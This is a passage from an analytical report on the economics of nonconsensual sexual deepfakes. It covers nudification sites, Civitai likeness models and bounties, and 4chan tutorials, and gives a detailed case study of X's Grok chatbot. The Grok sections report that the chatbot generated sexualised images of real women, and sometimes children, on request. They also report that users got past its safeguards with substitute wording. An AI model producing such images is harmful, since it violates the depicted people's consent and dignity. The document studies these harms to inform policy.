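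The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that one website claims to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million in commissions, at rates of up to 40 per cent. If that is true, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. The claim appears in an offer to recruit affiliates, so the operator has a reason to exaggerate. In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 Graphika report, Patane found the same figure but could not verify it.

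Another large service could cover its budget by selling to a small share of its visitors. A whistleblower told the German magazine Der Spiegel that the service spent around $3.5 million a year, according to *Nudify app’s plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*. At $16 for a month's subscription, about 18,200 subscriptions a month would cover that. Indicator counted 1.98 million visits to the service's main website in October 2025, so the service could cover its budget with sales from fewer than one visit in a hundred. Beyond that point, almost all additional revenue is profit, which gives the operator a strong reason to look for more customers and keep the ones it has.

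Much of the advertising for nudification services works like spam. Patane describes about 45,000 accounts on X, almost certainly automated or fake, that posted more than 74,000 advertisements for one service in eleven months. Hardly anyone reacted to the posts, but each cost almost nothing, so the campaign needs very few sales to pay for itself. These services therefore combine the two kinds of attack that Herley distinguished. The operator finds customers with cheap mass messages, and each customer supplies knowledge about a particular target that the operator could not collect at scale.

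Advertisements and social media seem to account for few visits. Of the visits to the institute's ten busiest sites, 52.5 per cent were direct (for example, from a typed address or a bookmark) and 25 per cent came from ordinary search results. Links on other websites supplied 16.1 per cent, social media 3.6 per cent and display advertisements 2.7 per cent. These shares understate the effect of promotion, because someone who first arrives through an advertisement and then returns ten times on his own counts as one advertising visit and ten direct visits.

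### Selling the service to new operators

Some operators also sell access to their software so that other people can open their own nudification sites. Five of the 20 sites in Gibson and colleagues' sample offered this, at prices from $20 to $299 and an average of $92. One site's $299 monthly plan, marketed to resellers, included a manager and a marketing plan. A new operator who buys such a plan needs a website, a brand and customers, but not a model or the skill to run one.

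A $299 monthly plan in the study allowed 3,000 images, or about 10 cents each. A reseller charging the average of 31 cents would recover the fee after selling 965 images, or about 46 to each of 21 subscribers. If he sold all 3,000, he would take in $930 and keep $631 before advertising costs. He pays a monthly fee that he can cancel if the site fails, instead of the original operator's fixed cost, which might have kept him out of the business.

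Resale also makes it harder to tell how many businesses there are. Lakatos reviewed 34 providers in 2023 and later examined 85 websites with Indicator, compared with the institute's 181. The samples differ too much to show a trend, and many of the sites may belong to the same people. The institute looked closely at 28 of the busier sites in its sample and found at least 12 groups of web addresses that seemed to share an operator. Some operators had several brands for different kinds of customer, and one ran separate promotional accounts aimed at users of different genders and sexual orientations. These operators can add a second website for little more than the cost of a new name and address, because the model behind it already exists.

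## Downloadable models of real people: Civitai

Anyone with a good enough computer doesn't need a nudification site, because many open-weight models run at home. Volunteers have also published tens of thousands of small add-on files that each let such a model generate images of a particular real person. Most of the files researchers have counted were on Civitai, a website founded in 2022 where people share image models and the pictures they make with them.

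### One file for each face

An open-weight image generator cannot reliably depict a particular woman unless its training data contained many pictures of her. To get around this, someone can make a person-specific model by training a small file on photographs of her, usually with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A generator that loads the file can put her likeness in any scene the user describes, whereas a nudification site mostly alters the photo it receives.

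The file is small because the training doesn't change the original model. One layer of a model is a grid of numbers, W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full retraining would adjust a million numbers. LoRA adjusts only two thin grids, for example A with 1,000 rows and 16 columns and B with 16 rows and 1,000 columns, and the generator uses W + AB in place of W. Together, A and B hold 32,000 numbers, about 3 per cent as many as W.

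In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found that many uploaders reported using as few as 20 photographs of a person, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes. Experienced members of MrDeepFakes had recommended at least 3,000 pictures.

Whoever trains the model file pays the whole fixed cost. If that cost is $10 in time and electricity and 400 people download the file, it averages 2.5 cents per download. The downloaders don't have to find photographs or learn how training works. They still need a capable graphics card or a website that runs the model for them, and Civitai had its own image generator. After that, each picture takes a little computing.

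### Almost 35,000 models

Hawkins and colleagues collected every model on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders used for models of identifiable people. By December 2024 there were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each. The 100 most popular models raise that average only slightly, since they account for just under 10 per cent of the downloads and the others averaged about 390.

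Downloads are a poor measure of how many people make fakes or how many fakes they make. Someone may download fifty models and never use them, or make a thousand pictures with one. Hawkins and colleagues made no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not determine how often people used the models for sexual pictures. About 14.5 per cent of the models had the tag "sexy", and fewer than 0.4 per cent had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to leave such tags off.

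The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two families of open-weight models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. These came from Civitai and from Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. More than 2,000 depicted identifiable people, and 96 per cent of those variants depicted women.

Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 46 depicted people in film and television, 25 musicians, 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities. No politician had their own model in that group, so these figures are weak evidence about political fakes, although the same kind of file would also work for forging a news photo. Uploaders also used the word "celebrity" loosely. More than 1,000 models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

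A public collection like this is skewed towards famous people, because a model of a film star has thousands of potential users, while somebody who trains a model of a neighbour has little reason to publish it. On the 4chan board described in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, the shared models were overwhelmingly of female celebrities, but requests for fakes of people who were not celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one. Counts of public models therefore miss much of the risk to private people.

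The 34,439 models came from 2,804 people. One uploaded 975, and about half uploaded just one. Few can have done it for money. Users could tip uploaders in Buzz, a virtual currency that Civitai sold, but the celebrity models had earned only about $1,500 in total, or roughly 4 cents each. Status may have mattered more. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) cites earlier research on Civitai that found creators of abusive content often gained prominence on the site.

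### Rewards for a missing face

Users who wanted a likeness that nobody had uploaded could offer a reward for it through "bounties", which Civitai introduced in late 2023. They described what they wanted, usually attached example images and offered an amount of Buzz, and other users competed to fulfil the request. When the feature was new, the technology news site 404 Media found at least one bounty for a private person with no significant presence online (*Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*).

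Ghosh and colleagues analysed 4,847 public bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and found 323 that asked for depictions of real people. Of these, 289 asked for depictions of women, 31 of men, one of a non-binary person, and two of several or unspecified people.

Across bounties of all kinds, rewards averaged $5.30 for those the researchers classed as safe for work and $6 for the rest. These figures are minimums, because some requesters discussed paying several entrants outside the system. A video on MrDeepFakes cost $87.50 on average, but about 62 per cent of all bounties asked for a LoRA, which was more useful than a video because the requester could use it repeatedly and pass it on to others.

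Ghosh and colleagues classed 299 of the 323 requests for real people as safe for work and 24 as not, but the "safe" requests could also lead to sexual fakes. They counted a request as unsafe only if Civitai had rated at least one of its example images R or higher. A request for a LoRA of an actress, with a red-carpet photograph attached, would be labeled "safe", but the finished file could also generate other images of her, including sexual ones.

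Sexual wording in a request for a real person did not change its label either, because the researchers' method put these requests in their own category before considering whether the text was sexual. Civitai also allowed only work-safe images of real people, which gave requesters a reason to choose modest examples. The 24 are therefore a minimum. Some of the 299 were probably as innocent as they looked, but the labels don't show how many.

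Many of these requests carried a Civitai notice that restricted them to work-safe, non-commercial images and let the person depicted ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86 per cent of the requests labelled safe but on only 14 of the 24 others. A target could ask for removal only if she happened to find the page. When users challenged one request, the requester said they were married to the woman in the pictures, which nobody on the site could check. Civitai prohibited bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some after that.

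### Unpaid teachers

To run these models at home, a person has to learn to combine a base model, an add-on and the software that runs them. Users on 4chan teach this for free. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied 282,154 posts made in a long-running 4chan thread between 9 June and 21 November 2025. They labelled 400 by hand and used those to train software that labelled the rest.

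Posts that gave instructions or shared tools made up only about 1.3 per cent of the total, but they had a wide reach because users linked the same written guides each time a new thread opened. The researchers used these guides to find 156 LoRAs depicting 141 female celebrities, and none of men. Private people were at risk too. One poster claimed to have followed the same instructions to make a model of every girl he knew.

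Asking for a finished picture rarely worked. Of 17,702 such requests, the researchers counted 62 (about 0.4 per cent) that got a reply containing a picture or a tool. The software probably missed some replies, but only a great many missed replies would change the conclusion. Free commissions still exist in places. On the board studied in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a small core of producers supplied fakes to people who asked, and one of them made 780 items.

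A requester who gets no answer can give up, pay a nudification service or learn to make the fake himself. Medeiros and colleagues could follow only the 391 people who used a name, since more than 95 per cent of posts were anonymous. Of these people, 71 began posting fakes after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of the 71 had exchanged posts with a teacher before they began. That does not prove that the teaching led them to make fakes, because people who are keen to make them are also the most likely to ask for help.

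### Payment companies and the 2025 ban

Before 2025 Civitai removed few models. By its own count, it removed 4,500 in 2024 for rule-breaking, duplicate uploads and requests from people depicted, equal to 1.4 per cent of the models published that year. In December 2024, uploaders added almost 2,400 celebrity models. Hawkins and colleagues read the rules of the time as covering the pictures on a model's page but not the model itself, so a file that could produce sexual images of an actress was acceptable if the pictures advertising it were decent.

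In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content. It also stopped uploaders earning money from likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site lost its card processor anyway, and on 19 May it announced that card payments would stop on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

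Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the removal of all models and images of real people, famous or private, even if the images were innocent. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* dates the announcement to Friday 23 May, perhaps because of time zones.

Civitai said it needed the change that week to continue talks with specialist payment firms. It also cited the Take It Down Act, an American law signed the same week, and the European Union's AI Act. The payment firms were probably the more immediate cause. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the American law applies to people who publish intimate images and to sites that host them, but not to suppliers of tools.

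### Where the models went

The ban gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and users had already begun saving copies. By July 2025 they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai in December 2024, and a smaller share of what existed by May 2025. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites reporting that Hugging Face left some of these models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

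Other copies went to an archive site that publishes no content rules. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found that models suddenly moved there en masse on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first round of new rules. Across eight sites, they identified 23,947 models whose developers had advertised them for uses that the main sites prohibit or restrict. About 12 per cent of these (roughly 2,900) were still reachable through the archive after their original hosts had banned them. But only 935 of the 23,947 were models of real people, and the rest were mainly for other sexual content or for copying protected characters and brands, so the 12 per cent may not apply to models of real people.

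Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models and other tools on 4chan rose in July and August 2025, and suggest that the ban may have pushed people there. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they have no baseline from before it. One July post suggests that the ban had an effect. The poster had found a model of one celebrity but not of two others, and complained that since the ban people had been forced to make new ones privately.

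Hosting also became scarcer that summer, when a second model-sharing site restricted celebrity models because of pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that pressure in 2025 mostly moved activity between forums.

These sources count files and posts, not the users who stopped looking. Civitai had offered a search box, a catalogue of faces and a generator on the same site. The models remained free for anyone who found a copy, but losing that convenience should matter most to people who barely want a fake, like the 300 hypothetical makers in the first section who gave up over an inconvenience equivalent to 60 cents.

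Some users may no longer need a model of a specific person. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes a European watchdog's tests of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, seven of which would undress a woman when given a plain instruction.

### What developers choose before release

Kamachee and colleagues trace much of this supply to decisions companies made before releasing their models. In April 2022 OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 on its own servers. It had filtered sexual images out of the training data, and it screened users' requests. In August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as a download. The training data included pornography, users could switch off the safety filter, and the company could not enforce its licence on people who had their own copies. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E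 2 to make sexual fakes of specific people, but models derived from the first Stable Diffusion became standard tools for making them.

Stable Diffusion's later versions were all downloadable, so comparing them is one way to separate the effect of training data from the effect of open release.

| Version | First release | Sexual images in training data | Sexual models on Civitai | Sexual models per 100 others |
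|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | August 2022 | Little filtering | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | November 2022 | Filtered out | 186 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 |

The drop from 37,075 to 186 overstates the filter's effect. The ratios imply that version 2 also had only about 930 non-sexual models, compared with roughly 75,000 for version 1, so hardly anyone adapted it for any purpose. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual models is a fairer measure, and it fell by about 60 per cent. But the filter may have helped make version 2 unpopular, since users complained that it was poor at sexual images and celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues call the pattern an association and allow that design changes or users' preferences may have contributed. They think Stability AI went back to training on sexual images with the XL version. If so, a developer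 that filters its data risks losing users to one that does not.

With enough further training, a user can also restore what a developer filtered out. Once one volunteer has done this and published the result, everyone can use it, as with the models of celebrities. Filtering therefore protects targets much better when the main websites refuse to host the retrained versions. Developers can try to make a model resist retraining, and in one experiment that Kamachee and colleagues cite, a model resisted it for up to 2,500 training steps. They describe most current methods of this kind as brittle.

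Developers of video models now face the same choices. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular families of open-weight video models and found no mention of a staged release or any protection against retraining. Only one report mentioned filtering sexual material from the training data, in a single sentence. The model family it covered still accounted for 62 per cent of the sexual video models the researchers found on Civitai and an archive of it, compared with 41 per cent of the non-sexual ones. Developers may have taken precautions that they left out of their reports, and the developer of another of the ten families said by email that it had filtered its data.

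Release terms can influence companies even when they cannot restrain individuals. In July 2025 Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models, and Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Civitai would remove Stability AI's core models from its own generator. People who had already downloaded the models could keep using them as before.

### Files that nobody can recall

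One objection is that all this comes too late. Users have downloaded celebrity models almost 15 million times, and the base models are on many private computers, so no company can recall them. One developer's precautions also achieve little if people making fakes can switch to another developer's model.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that making something harder to get reduces its use even when determined people can still find it. They cite research on digital piracy in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who can't find a tool for making a fake has no lawful way to get the same thing and may either give up or find another tool.

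Old files also become somewhat less useful over time. An add-on generally works only with the base model it was trained for, or a close relative, so volunteers have to make new likenesses for each generation of base models. They did so quickly when Flux appeared in August 2024, and uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month. If the next generation is harder to adapt, that should help most against forgeries that have to convince somebody, and less against sexual fakes, for which the old models are good enough.

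A stronger reply is that most people who make these fakes probably never run a model themselves. Kamachee and colleagues note that many perpetrators are minors with little technical skill. Celebrity models on Civitai averaged about 570,000 downloads a month up to the end of 2024, while the nudification sites counted by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had 40.1 million visitors a month a year later. Neither figure counts makers, and the periods differ, but the 70-to-one gap is hard to explain unless the websites reach far more people.

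The problem with this reply is that website operators can use the same files, which can't be recalled, and one good model is enough to serve all of an operator's customers. But operators also need web hosting and a way to take payment, and the companies that provide these can turn operators away.

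## Free fakes inside a social network: Grok on X

In December 2025 the social network X began letting all its users generate and edit images for free by writing to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has run inside X, which Musk also owns, since December 2024. Anyone can use it by naming it in a reply, and its answer appears in the same public thread. Users soon had it undress women, and sometimes children, in photos of real people. Unlike the operator of a new nudification site, X already had servers, paying subscribers and a huge audience.

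The release was a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for many people at once without a researcher arranging it. The price of a fake, the skill needed to make it and the effort of publishing it all fell to about zero together, and X then restored some of these barriers on known dates. However, nobody can separate the effect of the lower price from that of easier publishing. The press was also covering the feature at the time, and some makers probably learned about Grok that way. In a sample monitored by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, news coverage of synthetic NCII rose from 3,307 posts in December to 18,510 in January.

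### Four steps in one reply

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, divide the older way of making a sexual fake into four steps: finding a tool, obtaining and uploading a photo of the target, generating the image in private, and publishing it somewhere else. Each step took some effort. On X, the tool is already in the thread, the photo is often one the target has just posted, and Grok's answer is a public post, so a single reply completes all four steps.

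Grok therefore lowered several terms of the maker's decision rule at once. It was free, and the only skill it required was writing a sentence. It also removed the work of reaching an audience, which matters most for harassment. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that makers typically wrote their requests under pictures that women had posted, often in threads where each request was more vulgar than the last. The result appeared in front of the target and her followers. A customer of a nudification site who wants to humiliate a woman still has to post the file where people she knows will see it.

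Of the thousand hypothetical makers in the first section, 600 would make a fake if it were free but still took ordinary effort to make and an audience were as hard to find as usual. Some of the other 400 held back only because of those obstacles, so a tool like Grok could attract more than 600.

When many people ask for fake images in the same thread, each is less likely to be singled out, and each can see that others are not ashamed. This can offset the higher expected penalty of asking publicly, where others can see which account made the request.

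A maker still has to find and attach a photo if the target, such as a classmate, doesn't post pictures on X.

Grok's free images were cheap for xAI to make. At the 0.8 cents of computing per image assumed earlier for a nudification site, a million images would cost about $8,000, though Grok's real costs may be higher. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users, which would make the computing a marketing expense.

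### How many images, and who counted

The largest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit. Fontana and colleagues report the center's estimate that users generated millions of sexualised images of real people on X in the weeks after the release. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the center's figure for images of children as at least 23,000.

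*Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites another figure, an estimated peak of 6,700 sexual fakes an hour before X restricted the feature, but does not explain how it was measured.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. At its peak rate of 6,700 an hour, Grok would have needed more than twelve days of uninterrupted production to make two million images, and the busiest period lasted only about two weeks. Either the true peak was higher, or the larger estimate includes milder pictures that the hourly one leaves out. Even at 6,700 an hour, Grok would have needed only about six and a half hours to make as many images as the 42,986 videos that MrDeepFakes accumulated in almost six years. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because those videos were pornographic and a sexualised image may show somebody in a bikini.

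The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted requests instead of images. Using Brandwatch, a social media search tool, it found more than 428,000 posts between 1 November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January, which means at least 214,000 in about two weeks, or roughly 15,000 a day. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February, or 1,200 a day, and about 15,000 in March, or 500 a day.

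This kind of search misses requests that use unexpected words and counts requests that produced no image. The total is well below the millions the center reported, perhaps because the search missed requests and perhaps because some people made images without posting a public request.

| Date | What X did | Estimate or count | How it was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Opened image generation and editing to all users | Millions of sexualised images in the following weeks | Estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate |
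| Before 9 January 2026 | Kept it free | Peak of 6,700 sexual fakes an hour | Estimate cited by Daffalla and colleagues, no method given |
| 9 January | Limited images from the Grok account to paying users | Most of the 428,000 requests date from late December to 11 January | Keyword search by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| 14 January | Added safeguards against editing real people into revealing clothes | About 33,000 requests in February and 15,000 in March | The same keyword search |
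| 19 February to 27 March | Kept both limits | 1,526 abusive conversations in a sample of 50,041 with images | Software screening and a human check by Fontana and colleagues |

X also left much of the earlier material in place. The institute could still find sexualised images from December on the site in late March. In June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual fakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website.

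### What Grok produced after the restrictions

In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under a European rule that gives researchers access to public material, and X refused. They then set up ten accounts that visited the page listing Grok's replies at random times each day and saved the most recent conversations, about twenty per visit. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected 2,039,067 conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image Grok had made. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these.

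An open-weight AI model read each of the 50,041 conversations and flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to ask for a sexual image of a real person and Grok seemed to supply it. One of the researchers then checked all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the conversations with images. In 57 of them the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and without those the share is 2.94 per cent. Nobody could check these claims, and a harasser could make one falsely.

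The true share could be somewhat higher. The researchers tested the model on 200 conversations, half flagged and half not, and it caught about 98 per cent of the abusive ones. But almost all the conversations in the full set were unflagged, and if one in every hundred of those was abusive, the model missed about 470, which would raise the share to about 4 per cent. Pictures were also missing from 1,436 conversations, and X or the users may have deleted the worst ones. Even if all of these conversations were abusive, the share would stay below 6 per cent, not counting any that the model missed.

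Three of the researchers independently labelled the 200 test conversations and agreed substantially but not completely. They differed over whether a picture was intimate, and sometimes over whether it showed a real person.

About 60 per cent of the confirmed requests asked for more revealing clothing, which the safeguards of 14 January should have prevented. About 42 per cent asked Grok to remove clothing or increase nudity, and three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. A filter that judges each instruction separately can miss abuse that is obvious from the photo, the instruction and the result together. Fontana and colleagues recommend that platforms check all three before the chatbot posts anything.

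Abusive conversations appeared throughout the five weeks, making up a low single-digit percentage of the images on most days and slightly over 6 per cent on the worst. Of 19,998 people who requested images, 839 (4.2 per cent) obtained at least one that the researchers classed as abusive. Most of them appeared only once, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56 per cent of the abusive conversations, and the nine most active accounted for 309, or a fifth. Such repeat use is to be expected when each additional image is free. The researchers saw only a sample of Grok's replies, so some people who appeared once had probably made more.

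Blocking the nine busiest accounts would have prevented a fifth of the abuse in the sample, assuming their owners did not come back under other names. Fontana and colleagues conclude that restricting repeat users could reduce the problem but not end it.

### Who the targets were

About 86 per cent of the abusive conversations had one target, and an AI model classified 81 per cent of the targets as appearing female. The model labelled 25.1 per cent as content creators, 23.9 per cent as celebrities, 22.7 per cent as private individuals, 6.2 per cent as adult performers and 5.3 per cent as politicians. The rest were classed as "other". The two people named most often appeared in 28 conversations each, less than 2 per cent of the total. Musk was among the most frequently named.

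When people checked the labels, those for gender were almost always right, but those for public role were right only 52 per cent of the time. Two people looking at the same pictures and profiles also often disagreed about public role, because a photo rarely shows whether somebody is famous. Fontana and colleagues treat 22.7 per cent as a conservative figure for the share of private people, since some of the content creators and "others" were probably private. However, some small-time content creators could also have been labelled as private. If everyone in the three categories that the model most often confused were private, the share would be 64.5 per cent.

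The people targeted with Grok almost certainly included many private individuals. Anyone who had posted a single photo to a few dozen followers could become a target.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue writes that Grok "appears to have stopped producing the requested content", although people were still asking for it in March. Fontana and colleagues, whose study looked at something different, found abusive images throughout the period from mid-February to late March.

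The institute started with requests and checked what had happened to them, while Fontana and colleagues started with images Grok had already posted and looked for abusive ones. For example, if users made 10,000 abusive requests in a month and Grok refused 95 per cent of them, someone who read twenty of those threads would see about nineteen without a picture and might reasonably conclude that Grok had stopped making abusive images. Someone who collected every image Grok posted that month would find 500 abusive ones, or about 3 per cent of the total if Grok also posted 16,000 harmless images.

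The second researcher would report the same 3 per cent if users had made only 500 abusive requests and Grok had granted them all. Fontana and colleagues' figure likewise does not show how often Grok refused, because their sample of images leaves out refused requests. The institute's figure does not show this either, because the institute did not count how many of the 428,000 requests succeeded. Dividing one study's images by the other's requests would not give a refusal rate, since a keyword search and a random sample cover different conversations.

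The institute's count runs from before the restrictions to well after them. It shows that public requests fell by more than 90 per cent between the two busiest weeks and February, but it can't show why. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data from before 14 January for comparison, but their evidence establishes that the restrictions were incomplete, because at least 1,526 conversations got through in five weeks.

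Measuring how often Grok refuses would require sending it a known number of requests and counting the refusals. Reuters ran a similar test and found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said outright that those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the British regulator Ofcom announced an audit for February and March 2026 in which its staff would use Grok on X from accounts that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom's October update on its investigation gave no refusal rate.

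### What a paywall does

From 9 January, only paying subscribers could get images from the Grok account on X. Like the subscriptions on nudification sites, an invented fee of $8 a month would cut the number making fakes from 600 of the thousand hypothetical makers to 50. But people who already subscribe to X for other reasons pay nothing extra. If one in ten of the 550 who would otherwise stop already subscribed, 55 more would continue, for a total of 105.

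The timing fits a real effect from the paywall, since requests were concentrated in the period up to 11 January, two days after it was introduced and three days before the further safeguards. But press attention peaked in the same days, and novelty wears off, so requests might have fallen anyway. Requests are also an odd measure of a paywall, because people who haven't paid can still post them, though they don't get an image. The paywall would reduce requests only as people learned that asking was useless.

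The share of abusive images doesn't measure the paywall's effect either. If a fee drives away harmless and abusive users in equal proportion, the share stays at 3 per cent even when the number of fakes collapses. Fontana and colleagues' evidence about the people who remained is more useful. All the users in their study obtained images after the paywall, so if X enforced it consistently, 839 people made sexual fakes from paid accounts, even though paying by card normally ties an account to a name.

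Critics had other objections to the paywall. Fontana and colleagues summarise an audit by Lefkowitz (2026) of 43 incidents in which users got Grok to sexualise particular people. Lefkowitz found that users had avoided the safeguards by using substitute words, and argued that the paid tier made money from the feature without addressing the underlying risk. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called it "an insult" for Grok to let anyone willing to pay make such images, in a statement reproduced in nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. Virginia's lawsuit contends that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable".

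The criticism is right about incentives, because a company that charges for access may lose some paying customers if it blocks abusive requests. But the paywall can still reduce the number of fakes. In the invented example, the number of makers falls from 600 to 105 even if the company does nothing else, though the company still earns money from the 105. A safeguard that refuses abusive requests would work on subscribers and non-subscribers alike, so the partial failure of the 14 January safeguards matters more than the fee.

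Virginia also alleges that users could still make sexual images of people without their consent through Grok's separate app and website. If that is true, X had started charging for the route that published fakes automatically, but users could still make them elsewhere, save them and post them themselves.

### xAI's position

xAI, now renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, holds that the people who misuse Grok are responsible for what they make. In a statement quoted by AsiaOne, the company said that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It said it acted against the accounts of users who tried to defeat its safeguards, reported them to the police, and adjusted its protections as abusers changed tactics. It wants offenders prosecuted.

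xAI has also sued users. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the first case, in July 2026, against a South Carolina man whom xAI accuses of using Grok to make sexual images of children. By late November, the company had brought at least three such cases in federal courts.

Three lawsuits are few compared with the number of people making fakes. Fontana and colleagues found 839 makers in a partial sample from five weeks, so even if all three defendants had been among them, each maker's chance of being sued would have been about one in 280. Police may have charged others after the company's reports. The situation still resembles Becker's problem of a fixed enforcement budget spread over a growing number of offences, whereas a working safeguard applies to every request.

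Vergnolle doubts that xAI invested enough in such safeguards. She cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year. If both numbers are right, Grok had about 28 to 42 million users for each member of the team. Virginia points to xAI's published instructions for Grok, which told it to "assume good intent" and put few limits on sexual content. The state argues that most large AI developers had designed their products to prevent such images. xAI had marketed Grok from the beginning as a chatbot that would answer questions that other systems reject.

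### Where the cases stand

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation of X on 26 January. The Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create, and the Commission is examining whether X did this before and after it added Grok. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, one issue is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before the release. Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X* reports that the Commission had already ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026.

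Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, when the Commission had still not decided the case. She found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the law mentions Grok as a risk. One rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok belongs in the reports even if X claims it is a separate product, because it is either part of X's own service or a system related to it.

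The investigation is separate from the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in late 2025 for matters such as misleading blue checkmarks. X is contesting that fine, and in September 2026 the American government applied to support the challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Any penalty over Grok could meet similar opposition.

In the United Kingdom, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. Within days, X told Ofcom that the Grok account could no longer make intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept the case open, and the images that Fontana and colleagues collected from 19 February onwards support that decision. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI, which built the tool, was outside its jurisdiction because of limits in how the Act applies to chatbots (Ofcom, 2026).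 Its case is therefore only against X, as the social network that carried the images.

Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some accounts without verified ages could reach pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the duties specific to children without making a finding on them. It is now focusing on whether X met its duties on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent, and on how X handles reports and complaints. As of 14 October, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, the step before a decision, and it promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can also ask a court to order payment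 firms and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site.

In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits under consumer protection law on 23 November 2026 against SpaceX, X and the renamed xAI, among others. Virginia alleges that the companies misled the public about their safeguards, including in January, when X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. The state wants $2,500 for each wilful violation but has yet to prove how many there were. The courts have not ruled on either suit. xAI is also suing Minnesota over the state's ban on nudification tools.

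Malaysia and Indonesia acted faster than any of these authorities, temporarily banning Grok in January. The investigations in Brussels and London have each lasted more than ten months, while most of the requests were made within about two weeks. The prospect of penalties may still influence what xAI does next. Clubic reports that SpaceX, in its stock-market listing documents, put the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

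## How far cost and skill have fallen since 2018

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) puts "cost collapse" first among the ways generative AI changes deception. Prompts, templates and ready-made services now do work that used to need video editors, graphic designers and voice actors. The claim is broadly right for targeted fakes, but the costs of still images, video and voice fell at different times and by very different amounts.

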